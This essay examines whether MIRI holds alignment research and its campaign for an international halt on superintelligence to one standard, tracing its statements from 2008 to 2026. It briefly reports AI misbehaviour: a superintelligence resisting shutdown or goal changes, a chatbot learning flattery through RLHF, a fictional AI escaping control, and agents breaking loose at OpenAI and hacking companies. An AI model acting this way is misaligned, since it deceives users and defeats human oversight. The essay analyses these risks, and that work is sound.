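# From alignment research to treaty advocacy: whether MIRI judges the two by one standard

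## MIRI, the alignment problem and the proposal for a global halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California. For about twenty years its staff worked on the technical problem of how to build an AI more capable than people that would still do what its makers want. In 2023 they concluded that researchers were very unlikely to solve this problem in time, and the institute turned most of its effort to seeking an international agreement to stop the development of such AI. Both goals look very hard to reach. Critics have asked why MIRI treats difficulty as a reason to give up on the technical problem but as a reason to campaign for the agreement.

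### Superintelligence and alignment

Superintelligence is AI that substantially outperforms humans at essentially every cognitive task. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. *The Problem*, MIRI's long public statement of its case, describes a rough lower bound for superintelligence as a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times normal human speed. In a week, they would do about two hundred years of ordinary thinking. Technology would not advance ten thousand times faster, since experiments still take time, but MIRI expects such an AI to find ways of needing fewer experiments. Nobody has built a superintelligence, but MIRI expects that somebody will, partly because the leading AI companies are trying to and partly because AI increasingly does the work of improving AI.

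Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. The difficulty starts with how developers make modern AI. Ordinary software consists of instructions that a programmer wrote and can read, whereas a large language model consists of billions of numbers. An automatic process adjusts these over months of training until the outputs score well on some measure. Developers choose the measure and find out afterwards how the model behaves. Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that nobody can look at 500 billion numbers and tell what behaviour they add up to.

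Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a common training method, and MIRI describes it as the most important alignment technique in today's systems. It can produce behavior that developers did not intend. Suppose developers want a chatbot that gives helpful, truthful answers. They cannot measure helpfulness directly, so they ask people to rate the chatbot's answers and train it to produce the kind that people rate highly. People tend to give high ratings to flattery and a polished style, so the chatbot learns to flatter its users, which none of the developers wanted. Raters can spot flattery if they look for it. MIRI is more worried about work that raters cannot follow, such as a plan whose long-term consequences no human can trace, because the rating then measures only how good the plan looks.

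Researchers divide the problem into two parts. Outer alignment means choosing a target that would be safe for a very capable system to pursue. The flattery case is largely an outer alignment failure, since high ratings were the wrong target. Inner alignment means getting the system to adopt the chosen target. MIRI considers this the more fundamental problem because current methods shape what a system does during training but give developers no way to install a particular goal or confirm that it is there.

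MIRI thinks a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone, even if it bore humans no malice. Almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that keeps running, controls more resources and has nobody altering its goals. Humans could switch the system off, change it or build a rival, so they would be obstacles to nearly any goal it had. They also use land, energy and matter that it could put to other uses. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond soon and aggressively. That is far above the median answer of 5% in a late 2023 survey of nearly 3,000 AI experts by the research project AI Impacts, cited in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025).

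### The institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, which is close to the opposite of MIRI's present aim. They assumed that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. Yudkowsky looked into that assumption and decided that he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to alignment, which he called "the Friendly AI problem".

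Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, recounts this history and the changes of direction that followed in the *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. From about 2006 to 2012, the staff mostly tried to build communities of people interested in reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something similarly bad). In 2013 they moved to agent foundations, a theoretical study of how goal-directed reasoning works. Between 2017 and 2020 they concentrated on research directions that involved much more engineering, but at the end of 2020 MIRI's leaders judged that these had largely failed. MIRI then spent two years looking for another plan.

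In 2023 the institute put policy and public communication ahead of research, though it continued some alignment work at a lower priority. Its policy objective was to make the major governments more likely to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until human understanding of it has changed drastically. Bourgon added that MIRI would consider it an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence, so the institute's objection is to building it now. In a footnote to the same update, Bourgon's colleague Lisa Thiergart disagreed with the new priorities. She thought MIRI had more to offer through research in the medium and long term, and she did not expect much success with regulation within one to three years.

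MIRI's three public leaders are Bourgon, Nate Soares and Yudkowsky. Bourgon, who had been chief operating officer and handled much of the daily management, took the senior role in a reshuffle announced in 2023. Soares, a former Google engineer who joined in 2014 and had been executive director, became president. MIRI's *Team* page lists Yudkowsky only as co-founder, though he remains its best-known writer. It also lists several technical governance researchers, who study questions such as how an AI treaty might be written and verified.

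Soares has not grown more hopeful. He said on a podcast in the autumn of 2026 that humanity more likely than not has less than a decade left, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*. He added that he does not think this outcome is inevitable and that he does everything he can to prevent it. He argued that nations should treat a rogue superintelligence as at least as serious a danger as nuclear weapons. He could imagine supporting air strikes on data centres, even Canadian ones, if the people running them had a real chance of building such a superintelligence.

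### The book

The fullest popular statement of MIRI's view is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published on 16 September 2025. They argue that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence using anything like current techniques and understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die."

They argue for it roughly as follows. Developers grow AI systems without understanding what they have grown. Training a system to succeed at long and difficult tasks also makes it goal-directed, in the modest sense that a chess engine behaves as if it wanted to win. The resulting goals will be strange and will not include human welfare. A superintelligence pursuing such goals would win any conflict with humanity. Engineers can test their safety methods only on AI that is too weak to kill everyone, but those methods must work the first time they are used on AI that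 is strong enough to do so. The middle of the book is a story in which an AI called Sable escapes its developer's control and eventually destroys humanity.

In the last part, Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international treaty to shut down all research that could lead to superintelligence. The treaty would include monitoring of AI chips and be backed by the threat of force against data centres that break the rules.

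Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recalled in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that the book became an immediate bestseller, that *The New Yorker* and *The Guardian* named it among the best books of 2025, and that its admirers ranged from Steve Bannon to the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio. Many reviewers were less kind. Stephen Marche in *The New York Times* compared reading it to being with annoying students trying mushrooms, Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found it less coherent than the authors' earlier writing, and Kraus judged the central thesis unproven. Transformer's *Book Review*, by a critic who shares much of the authors' fear, faulted them for not explaining why governments should take these particular measures and why milder ones would fall short.

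### The proposed halt

MIRI wants an internationally enforced halt, with no fixed end date, to work that advances toward superintelligence. Its Technical Governance Team published a draft agreement in November 2025, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) condenses. Under the draft, the United States and China would join first and other countries later, and the parties would check on one another mainly by tracking AI chips. The halt would last until there was a safe way to end it, for instance because researchers, perhaps with enhanced cognitive abilities, had solved alignment.

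The Future of Life Institute, PauseAI and ControlAI also campaign for a ban or a pause. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, ControlAI's founder, Miotti (2026), urged governments not to wait for another "warning shot", an AI accident serious enough to alarm them but not fatal to humanity.

### The charge of inconsistency

*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* is by a reader with a background in academic social science and national security who knew little about AI and hoped to learn from the book how Yudkowsky and Soares thought international cooperation would work. The book had little on the subject, which they acknowledge is outside their expertise. The reviewer found it jarring that such a pessimistic book should end in "rosy optimism about international cooperation", and compared the plea for a treaty to asking a homeowners' association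 for a stern resolution when a drug war is about to start on the street.

That is a complaint about tone as much as logic. Set out as an argument, it becomes harder to wave away:

1. MIRI rejects alignment research as the way to survive because it is very unlikely to succeed in time.
2. An enforced worldwide halt also looks very unlikely.
3. MIRI nevertheless recommends the halt as the way out.
4. So either MIRI holds the two proposals to different standards, or the halt is merely the last option left on its list and MIRI is presenting it as a plan.

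A critic can find support for the first three premises in MIRI's own publications. Bourgon wrote in the 2024 update that the alignment field was "very unlikely" to progress fast enough to prevent extinction. In *The Problem*, MIRI calls the odds of aligning a superintelligence built in the next decade "extraordinarily low" and doubts that even a well-funded crash programme would recognise a correct solution.

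Bourgon used the same words about the halt, writing that policy efforts of this kind "seem very unlikely to save us". He also admitted that the obstacles to an agreement were so obvious that MIRI had, until recently, put much more hope in a technical solution. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) believe that their proposal would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, but they say in the abstract that the political will to do so does not yet exist.

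MIRI is just as explicit about its recommendation. It writes in *The Problem* that the main way it sees to avoid catastrophe is for nobody to build superintelligence, at least until scientists agree that they can do it safely. The heading of the policy section states that catastrophe "can be averted" by a sufficiently aggressive response from governments, but doesn't mention that MIRI thinks such a response is improbable.

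A critic could also argue that MIRI treats political and scientific change differently. When told that governments lack the will to sign, MIRI answers that this is often true of a policy "right up until it suddenly isn't", and that a crisis or a swell of public support could change matters quickly. A commenter under the 2024 update had made a similar point about science. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the substance they thought light travelled through, and then Einstein published special relativity. The commenter estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever formed an original approach to alignment, which is weak evidence that the problem will stay unsolved. The critic will say that a young science can change as suddenly as politics, and that MIRI should explain why it counts on sudden change in politics but discounts it in alignment research.

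The two halves of the conclusion are different accusations. If MIRI uses two standards, it reasons inconsistently, because it treats "very unlikely" as a decisive objection to one proposal and as a mere difficulty for the other. If MIRI is naming a last remaining option, its reasoning can be sound, just as people in a burning building may sensibly run for the only door they have not tried, even if they doubt it will open. The complaint is then that MIRI is not being candid. Someone who hears that a treaty can avert catastrophe may think MIRI judges the treaty to have decent prospects, and give money or political support on that basis, when MIRI believes only that everything else is worse.

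The first premise depends on MIRI's reasons for expecting alignment research to fail, and on whether the low odds are why it changed course. The second combines two questions: whether governments could be persuaded to agree to a halt, and whether the halt would hold if they did. The third depends on what MIRI means when it recommends something it expects to fail. Even if all three are true, the charge of a double standard follows only if "very unlikely" refers in both cases to the chance of reaching the same end point under the same conditions.

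## What MIRI said about alignment and coordination, 2008 to 2026

MIRI's leaders now have more hope in governments than in alignment researchers. For most of the institute's history, they thought global coordination, meaning getting everyone who could build a dangerous AI to hold back, was close to futile. They hoped instead that a small, competent group could solve enough of the alignment problem to make coordination unnecessary. Both views changed, but at different times and by different amounts.

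### Plans that needed few people

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter for a book on global catastrophes, Yudkowsky sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate for them to work. A unanimous strategy fails if even one small group defects, and he called such strategies unworkable. A majority strategy needs most members of some large body, such as the voters of a country or the states in the United Nations. He thought this could work for people who had decades to build a movement, but he warned that history books leave out the many movements that came to nothing. A local strategy needs only enough talent, will and money in one place to finish a particular task. He considered local strategies generally the most plausible, since raising a hundred million dollars is hard but far easier than changing world politics.

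He did not think the local task would be easy. A project could build an AI that successfully pursued something people turned out not to want, which he called a philosophical failure, or one that did not work as its designers expected, which he called a technical failure. But one group could try to avoid both without the rest of the world's permission.

On this scheme, a voluntary worldwide ban on dangerous AI is a unanimous strategy, because a single laboratory could undo it by ignoring it. MIRI's present proposal is closer to a majority strategy, because the states that joined would be prepared to stop outsiders by force and so would not need everyone's consent. The proposal would still need the support of most of the powerful governments and, if Yudkowsky was right in 2008, a lot of time.

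Over the following decade, Yudkowsky developed his preference for local strategies into a more specific idea, which he called a pivotal act. One actor would use a limited aligned AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His usual example was an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips on which developers train large models. He used this example to illustrate how powerful the AI would have to be, and said it was not the actual plan.

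The AI in a pivotal act has to carry out one very difficult task without causing a catastrophe, and then stop. It does not have to fully share human values or be fit to run the world. Yudkowsky thought even this was extremely hard, but easier than building a superintelligence that people could trust with everything. A pivotal act also required almost nothing from governments, which was a large part of its appeal to him because he doubted that the world's major powers could ever act together.

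A pivotal act is a way of imposing a halt. MIRI's change of course in 2023 was therefore smaller than it looks from outside, because its leaders already believed, as they do now, that somebody has to prevent the rest of the world from building a lethal AI. They used to expect a small group with an aligned AI to do this, and they now want governments to do it with inspectors and, if necessary, air strikes.

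Yudkowsky set out his low opinion of institutions at length in the book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), where he wanted to explain why systems fail to make obvious improvements. One of his examples is a liquid food that American hospitals gave intravenously to babies who could not digest normally. Its soybean-based fat damaged their livers, and some of the babies died, although European doctors already had a fish-oil version that seemed much safer. Hardly anybody wanted this to continue, but the doctors, regulators and manufacturers each stood to lose by trying to change it alone, so it went on for years.

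Readers who accept this picture will not expect governments to deal well with a threat as unfamiliar as superintelligence. But the book's analysis also fits the race between AI companies, where a company that stops alone drops out without ending the race. The standard remedy for such a trap is a binding agreement, so the book is not an argument against treaties, though Yudkowsky was not yet campaigning for one.

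### Hope in alignment runs out

Soares announced the end of MIRI's engineering-heavy research push in December 2020. MIRI quoted him in its 2024 update as saying the push had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

In late 2021 Yudkowsky went beyond Soares's judgment of one research programme and assessed the whole situation in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, an exchange with anonymous questioners. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human breadth of ability.) He called it "incredibly grim" and said he saw no way out through hard work alone. He said people could hope for a miracle, meaning that some part of his understanding would turn out to be wrong, and prepare to make use of it.

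One questioner asked Yudkowsky whether he was pessimistic mainly because of technical difficulties or because of the difficulty of coordinating people. He answered "Technical difficulties," but much of his explanation concerned coordination. Even if the social situation improved vastly, he expected everybody to die, because a few cooperating AI projects could not prevent somebody else from building AGI between three months and two years later. He thought a handful of major governments could not prevent it either if they "aren't willing to start nuclear wars over things".

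He thought that limited cooperation would gain very little time, and that the time would be useless to people who did not know how to align an AI. He could therefore regard the technical problem as decisive while also thinking that coordination was inadequate. He did not say what would happen if governments were willing to go to war over AI.

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". Kraus describes it as ostensibly an April Fool's Day joke and quotes its opening, in which Yudkowsky said it was obvious that humanity "isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". The second half of that remark is about people and institutions rather than mathematics. Yudkowsky proposed that people measure dignity by how much they raised the odds of survival, even if the odds were tiny and rose only slightly. The post matches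 what he had said a few months earlier and what he published two months later, although its date allowed readers to treat it as a joke.

That later post, *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (June 2022), is a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster. In the fourth, Yudkowsky argued that the world cannot simply decide not to build AGI, because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing their algorithms. He estimated that about two years after the leading developer could build an AI able to destroy the world, five others could do the same. As the technology became cheaper, ever weaker groups could build one. If the largest developers all agreed to refrain, they would postpone the deadline for solving alignment but not remove it.

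He said the deadline would go away only if progress in both computer hardware and software came to a severe and complete halt over the whole Earth. In 2022 he mentioned this just to show how much coordination would have to achieve, but it is close to what MIRI proposes today.

Soares was just as doubtful about governments. In October 2022 he published *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, a reply to people who expected an early AI accident to make governments act sensibly. He argued that the COVID-19 pandemic had given governments every reason to stop gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them, and they had not stopped it. He doubted they would respond better to a frightening AI accident, which would be harder to understand. At that point neither of MIRI's two best-known figures had publicly expressed much hope for alignment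 or coordination.

### The change in 2023

Less than six months later, in March 2023, TIME published Yudkowsky's article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He called on governments to impose an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted states to track GPU sales and to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules. He also wanted the nuclear powers to accept some risk of nuclear war if that was necessary to prevent a large training run.

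In 2021 Yudkowsky said that governments could not help unless they were willing to fight over AI, and in 2022 he said that a moratorium would have to cover the whole Earth. In his 2023 TIME article he asked for both. His standard for an adequate agreement had hardly changed, but he now thought such an agreement was worth asking for in public.

He was no more hopeful about alignment. About sixty years had passed between the first proposals for AI and the systems of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe enough not to kill everyone could easily take half that long. Thirty years is a bleak estimate for someone who expects superintelligence much sooner, but he does think people can eventually solve the problem.

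The article did better than MIRI had expected. It was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week, and reporters raised it at a White House press briefing.

Bourgon explained the institute's change of course in MIRI's strategy update of January 2024. He gave three reasons:

- OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of the staff had expected. They already thought AGI might be close, and these models made some of them think that developers might need few or no further algorithmic advances to build one that could destroy the world.
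- The public and policymakers listened to arguments about extinction more readily than MIRI had expected, and reacted reasonably. Bourgon cited the reception of the TIME article and of a podcast interview that Yudkowsky gave in February 2023.
- The range of opinions that people treat as respectable had moved, including among AI researchers. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent scientists, had spoken out. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

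The strength of GPT-4 is a reason to think that alignment researchers and diplomats both have less time, and it gives no reason for hope in governments. Only the change in opinion, among the public and officials and then among scientists, could make an agreement look more likely. Bourgon had seen some of that change at a Senate forum, where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened the meeting by asking everyone present for their probability of a doomsday scenario. MIRI would not have predicted such interest at the start of the year. None of this was evidence that a government would sign an agreement, and whether it was good enough evidence to change strategy is a separate question.

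Bourgon wrote that hope of anyone finding a technical solution in time had declined, while the moderate success of MIRI's public communication had raised its hope for that work. The situation still looked bleak to him, but "a little less bleak" than a year before. He thought policy efforts were very unlikely to work, but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to succeed.

Bourgon also took a different view of warning shots from the one Soares had taken fifteen months earlier. He wrote that even if policymakers rejected a halt for now, it might be a critical time to set precedents and do groundwork that others could build on if a major AI disaster short of extinction later alarmed governments and voters. That work would be a poor use of effort if such a disaster would change little.

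The update reported a poll of most of MIRI's researchers from the autumn of 2023, in which the median respondent expected AGI in nine years. The mean was 14.6 years, raised by one answer of 52. Yudkowsky had written in 2008 that a majority strategy takes decades. MIRI adopted one despite these forecasts, so it was relying on public opinion to move much faster than he had once thought it could.

### Disagreement inside MIRI

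In a footnote to the update, Bourgon wrote that people at MIRI had different levels of hope about technical alignment. Soares and Yudkowsky, MIRI's two best-known figures, believed that humanity should not attempt it at its current level of intelligence. They thought that people should first enhance their intelligence, for instance by uploading (running a copy of a human brain on a computer), and that the enhanced people should then work out alignment. So when Soares and Yudkowsky call alignment nearly hopeless, they mean for unenhanced people working against a deadline.

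A commenter who wrote as one of MIRI's staff added under the update that, as far as they knew, Soares had not flatly said that alignment was extremely difficult, unlike Yudkowsky, and that some colleagues were much more optimistic than Soares. The commenter was still comfortable relying on the premise that researchers would not solve alignment in time, and would be much less keen on government intervention without it. MIRI's case for a treaty therefore depends on its pessimism about alignment. Someone who became optimistic about alignment would lose much of the reason for wanting a halt, even if a halt were easy to arrange.

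Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research programme, dissented from the new priorities in another footnote. She accepted that MIRI could be useful in the short term by pushing for effective regulation, but she wanted it to hire more empirical researchers to support that regulation, for example by working out how a safety standard could measure whether a system is dangerous.

Thiergart also wanted to persuade different people: regulators, scientific advisers to governments, and decision-makers inside the AI companies. She thought they lacked strong technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, and that MIRI might be unusually well placed to supply these. The new strategy relied instead on public argument, much of it philosophical. She expected more from influencing the companies and building a consensus among researchers than from early regulation.

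She disagreed more about where MIRI should work than about whether alignment is solvable. Though a senior staff member who shared the institute's alarm, she had little confidence in quick political success. MIRI took part of her advice and soon set up a Technical Governance Team to study the technical side of regulation, with Thiergart and Peter Barnett as its first two members.

### The off switch

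MIRI also asked governments that would not agree to a halt to at least build an "off switch", Bourgon's term for the legal and technical capability to shut down a dangerous project or impose an indefinite moratorium if policymakers later decide they must.

In May 2024, MIRI said this would involve AI companies and governments planning ahead for a shutdown, adopting international rules for controlling the computing power that AI needs, and setting up quick procedures for using those controls. In practice, states would need to know where the chips are and who has the authority to turn them off, but they would not yet have to turn any off.

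Governments could build an off switch without first accepting that superintelligence would kill everyone. They would only have to think that they might one day want to stop AI development. The harder decision, whether to use the switch, would still come later, and the switch would be useless if nobody used it in time. MIRI presented the switch as a step to take while it worked to convince governments of its full case.

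MIRI still tells supporters on its *Take Action* page that policy work is especially valuable when it helps move the United States and other countries toward an off switch. It also recommends raising general awareness, because decision-makers will have to respond to developments that no specific policy anticipates. In June 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI developer, endorsed something similar, writing that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. MIRI reported this to its readers and urged them to ask their representatives to support an international halt, which goes well beyond what Anthropic had endorsed.

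### From the strategy to the campaign

MIRI gives different dates for its change of course. Bourgon placed it in 2023, while MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), a June newsletter, refers to a pivot in 2024. MIRI probably began to work differently in 2023 and announced the change in January 2024. On 29 November 2023, Bourgon's *Written statement* (2023) to the Senate forum still used the old description of MIRI, as a research nonprofit that studied the technical challenges of making smarter-than-human AI safe.

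In MIRI's April 2024 newsletter, Harlan Stewart, who had just joined the staff, wrote that MIRI had become "increasingly pessimistic" about solving alignment in time. It had become "more hopeful (relatively speaking)" about agreements between governments to hold back frontier AI for a very long time. Stewart was comparing MIRI's hope with what it had been before, not claiming that an agreement was likely. He added that the world would have to use the time gained to find some realistic path forward, but he did not name one.

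The next month, Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, wrote more bluntly in the communications strategy that MIRI wanted to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide and that nothing less would prevent human extinction. She conceded that this would not be easy and that MIRI did not seem close to getting the laws it wanted. She called this approach "the most viable path", again comparing it with the alternatives.

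Duleba also explained how MIRI expected to persuade governments. Politicians normally form coalitions by trading concessions, and she feared that this would weaken any serious AI law until it was useless. She thought policymakers would pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they truly understood that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. MIRI therefore planned to address policymakers and their advisers, particularly people with national security experience, as well as the voters whom politicians want to please. It would leave protests and grass-roots organising to others.

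Several people had advised her to be more diplomatic. She refused, partly because other groups were already taking the pragmatic approach and partly because she thought only the full message could motivate such drastic measures. She promised that MIRI would tell the truth as it knew it, which invited people to judge the institute's later publicity by whether MIRI also said how unlikely success was.

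In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Yudkowsky and Soares again contrasted a lethal default outcome with an available escape. They wrote that the situation is "not hopeless", since nobody has built superintelligence yet and people can still prevent it. That is consistent with Bourgon's "very unlikely", because even a 2% chance of rescue would not be hopeless. But the two phrases would give readers quite different impressions.

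MIRI (2025) quoted the passage when it launched its first fundraiser in six years. It didn't repeat Bourgon's estimate of the odds, but it did say that world leaders were a long way from starting to coordinate a response. It also described its main work from 2000 to about 2022 as technical research on making smarter-than-human AI safe. This account is simpler than Bourgon's because it leaves out the founders' original aim and the years of community-building.

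The institute's budget shows how far its work had changed. For 2026 it projected spending about $8 million, including $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, a category that now included most of its governance work. It still supported a small amount of its own alignment research.

MIRI asked for $6 million, with $4.4 million to come from donors and the rest from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which would match the first $1.6 million they gave. The campaign raised just over $1.8 million and secured all of the matching money. The $1.8 million must exclude the match, since the fund would pay in full only after donors had given $1.6 million. The total was therefore about $3.4 million, a little over half the target. MIRI had said before the campaign that it did not know how many of its old funders would support the new work. By June 2026 it said that further generous donations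 would allow bolder plans.

### Statements in 2026

The staff's position had hardened by then. In the same June newsletter, MIRI described a study in which its Technical Governance Team compared four ways governments might respond to AI that is on track to surpass humans. MIRI wrote that every response except a halt carried an unacceptably large risk of catastrophic harm. This claim concerns what a halt would achieve if governments adopted one, not whether they will.

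MIRI writes on its *About* page that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency". It says that alignment is not on track to be solved before the leading companies build smarter-than-human AI, and that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether until someone solves alignment.

In their anniversary post of 16 September 2026, Yudkowsky and colleagues looked back on a year of events that would once have seemed like science fiction. Anthropic's Mythos model had hacking abilities on the level of a nation state. AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May, and in July agents hacked other companies. In January, Congressman Brad Sherman held up the book in the chambers of Congress. The post opens "in celebration of still being alive and fighting". Its tone is very different from that of the April Fool's post of 2022.

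Later that autumn, MIRI published a position paper by Aaron Scher, which Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on behalf of the institute. Scher began by observing that MIRI had warned of extinction for over two decades but policymakers had only recently become aware of the danger. MIRI also wrote that the global conversation on AI had begun, citing the recent incidents and calls from AI company heads and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown of the industry.

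MIRI had also begun to collect evidence on China. A memo by Joe Rogero, which MIRI updated in October 2026, compiles statements by the Chinese government and prominent figures that MIRI takes to show China has been willing to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. If that reading is right, some of the grounds for hope already existed when Yudkowsky published *Inadequate Equilibria*, and MIRI's leaders either missed them or gave them little weight.

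### How far each verdict moved

| Date | Statement | Alignment | Coordination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2008 | Yudkowsky's chapter | Hard, but one capable group could attempt it | Unanimous action is unworkable, and majority action takes decades |
| Late 2021 | *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* | The main reason for pessimism | A few governments could buy two years at most unless they would fight over AI |
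| April 2022 | "Death with dignity" | Humanity will not solve it | Humanity will not "even try very hard" |
| June 2022 | *AGI Ruin* | Researchers have to succeed before a deadline | Only a complete worldwide stop would remove the deadline |
| October 2022 | Soares on warning shots | | Even an alarming accident would probably change little |
| March 2023 | TIME article | Could easily take thirty years | Governments should impose a worldwide moratorium |
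| January 2024 | MIRI's strategy update | Very unlikely in time | Also very unlikely, but better than any other known plan |
| September 2025 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Current methods would lead to extinction | "Not hopeless" |
| June 2026 | MIRI's newsletter | | A halt is the only response without an unacceptable risk |

MIRI's view of alignment changed earlier and more than its view of coordination. In 2017 MIRI was still hopeful enough about technical work to begin a major new research push. By December 2020 its leaders had given up on that push, and by April 2022 Yudkowsky was writing that humanity was obviously not going to solve alignment. Bourgon reported a further loss of hope in 2023, but most of the loss had happened before then, while MIRI's leaders still had a low opinion of coordination.

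MIRI's leaders became more hopeful about coordination once, in 2023, and only slightly. Bourgon gave no percentages, but wrote of "a glimmer of hope" and "a little less bleak". The leaders had thought an agreement scarcely worth pursuing, and now thought it very unlikely but worth most of the institute's effort. They have since campaigned for it with growing confidence and take some encouragement from events in 2026, but in these statements they do not say that a halt has become likely. They came to rank the treaty above alignment mainly because their hopes for alignment had fallen so far.

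## What is claimed of each route, and what a consistent standard asks

Yudkowsky and Soares write that people can still prevent superintelligence, while Bourgon writes that efforts to prevent it will very probably fail. The first claim is about what is possible and the second is about what is likely. Much of the dispute over MIRI's consistency comes from confusing these kinds of claim, and from comparing two proposals with different end points. On the alignment route, people survive the arrival of superintelligence because researchers solve alignment before anyone builds it, without a halt. On the treaty route, people survive because governments enforce a halt and somebody then finds a safe way to end it (the exit).

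### Four meanings of "achievable"

Someone who calls a route achievable might mean any of these:

1. It is technically possible.
2. It is possible if governments want it.
3. It is likely.
4. It is likelier to work than the alternatives.

MIRI makes the first claim about both routes. Scher and colleagues consider their agreement technically sufficient for now, though they warn that advances in AI could weaken it. MIRI writes in *The Problem* that it expects there are ways in principle to build AI without the defects of current systems. It calls this a long-term hope but doesn't regard alignment as impossible.

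Most of MIRI's hopeful statements are versions of the second claim. MIRI says catastrophe "can be averted" if governments respond aggressively enough, but getting that response is nearly all of the difficulty. Scher and colleagues add that there would be political will to act if people, including world leaders, understood how extreme the risks are. This statement is also conditional, and it leaves open how likely leaders are to understand.

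MIRI does not make the second claim about alignment without a halt. It doubts that a well-funded crash programme would work, for organisational as well as technical reasons. Its organisers would have to find the few people able to recognise a good answer among many with an incentive to oversell their own, and give those few the authority to reject every proposal if all were bad. MIRI therefore thinks determined governments could get a halt but could not get alignment in the time available.

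MIRI does not make the third claim about either route. Bourgon wrote in MIRI's 2024 update that policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us". In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, Barnett and Scher (2025) think there is currently too little consensus or political will for a halt, so they mainly ask for the off switch.

The fourth claim is in the second half of Bourgon's sentence: "all other plans we know of seem even less likely to succeed." This is MIRI's most exact statement on the subject, because it describes the treaty as not likely to succeed, but more likely to than the alternatives. Duleba's "most viable path" is the same kind of claim, as is Barnett and Scher's judgment that a halt is the most credible path to avoiding extinction.

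MIRI also ranks the options by how dangerous they are. Barnett and Scher rated four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. They gave the halt a low risk of losing control of AI, of misuse and of war, and a middling risk of locking in a bad regime. They gave a US government race to build superintelligence first a high risk of everything except misuse. These ratings describe how dangerous each course would be if the world took it, not how likely the world is to take it. "Difficult to implement" appears separately in the halt's list of drawbacks. When Scher and colleagues call a halt the only acceptable solution, they are likewise talking about the risks they would tolerate, so they could hold that view and still think a halt has almost no chance.

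### What MIRI tells its peers and what it tells the public

The 2024 update was written for readers who already knew the field. Other readers got the book's phrase "not hopeless", and MIRI's fundraising appeal (2025) added that humanity "has the ability to hit the brakes". That statement concerns only the second claim, since humanity could have this ability and not use it.

The op-eds follow a similar pattern. Soares (2026), in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, an article for the news outlet Zeteo, wrote that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, the "most likely outcome" is that everyone dies. This is a little more cautious than the book's claim that everyone "will die". The title implies that there is a way to prevent this, but not that it is likely to work.

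Bourgon gave the general public a much fuller account in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (May 2026), an interview with the podcast host Spencer Greenberg. He called an international agreement "the only really good shot we have", but said that the political will was missing and that he didn't know how to get from the present to a consensus among world leaders. He sympathised with people who find the situation hopeless, and compared it with the 1950s, when many sensible people thought a nuclear war was only a matter of time. He closed by saying that an agreement is possible and "within reach".

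The podcast's audience heard that a halt is possible, that it is better than the alternatives and that nobody knows how to bring it about. They didn't hear that it is "very unlikely". Bourgon's reason for putting it hopefully was that the more people talk of failure as inevitable, the more inevitable it becomes. He may be right, but if hopeful talk is a means of getting a treaty, listeners should not treat it as a forecast.

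The interview does contain one difference in substance. Greenberg asked whether a sufficiently intelligent AI would almost certainly be a disaster. Bourgon replied that on some days he would put the chance at 75% or more and on others at 25%, and that he didn't spend much time on exact figures. In *The Problem*, MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% without an aggressive policy response. This looks like a disagreement between colleagues rather than one message for insiders and another for outsiders, since *The Problem* is as public as the podcast.

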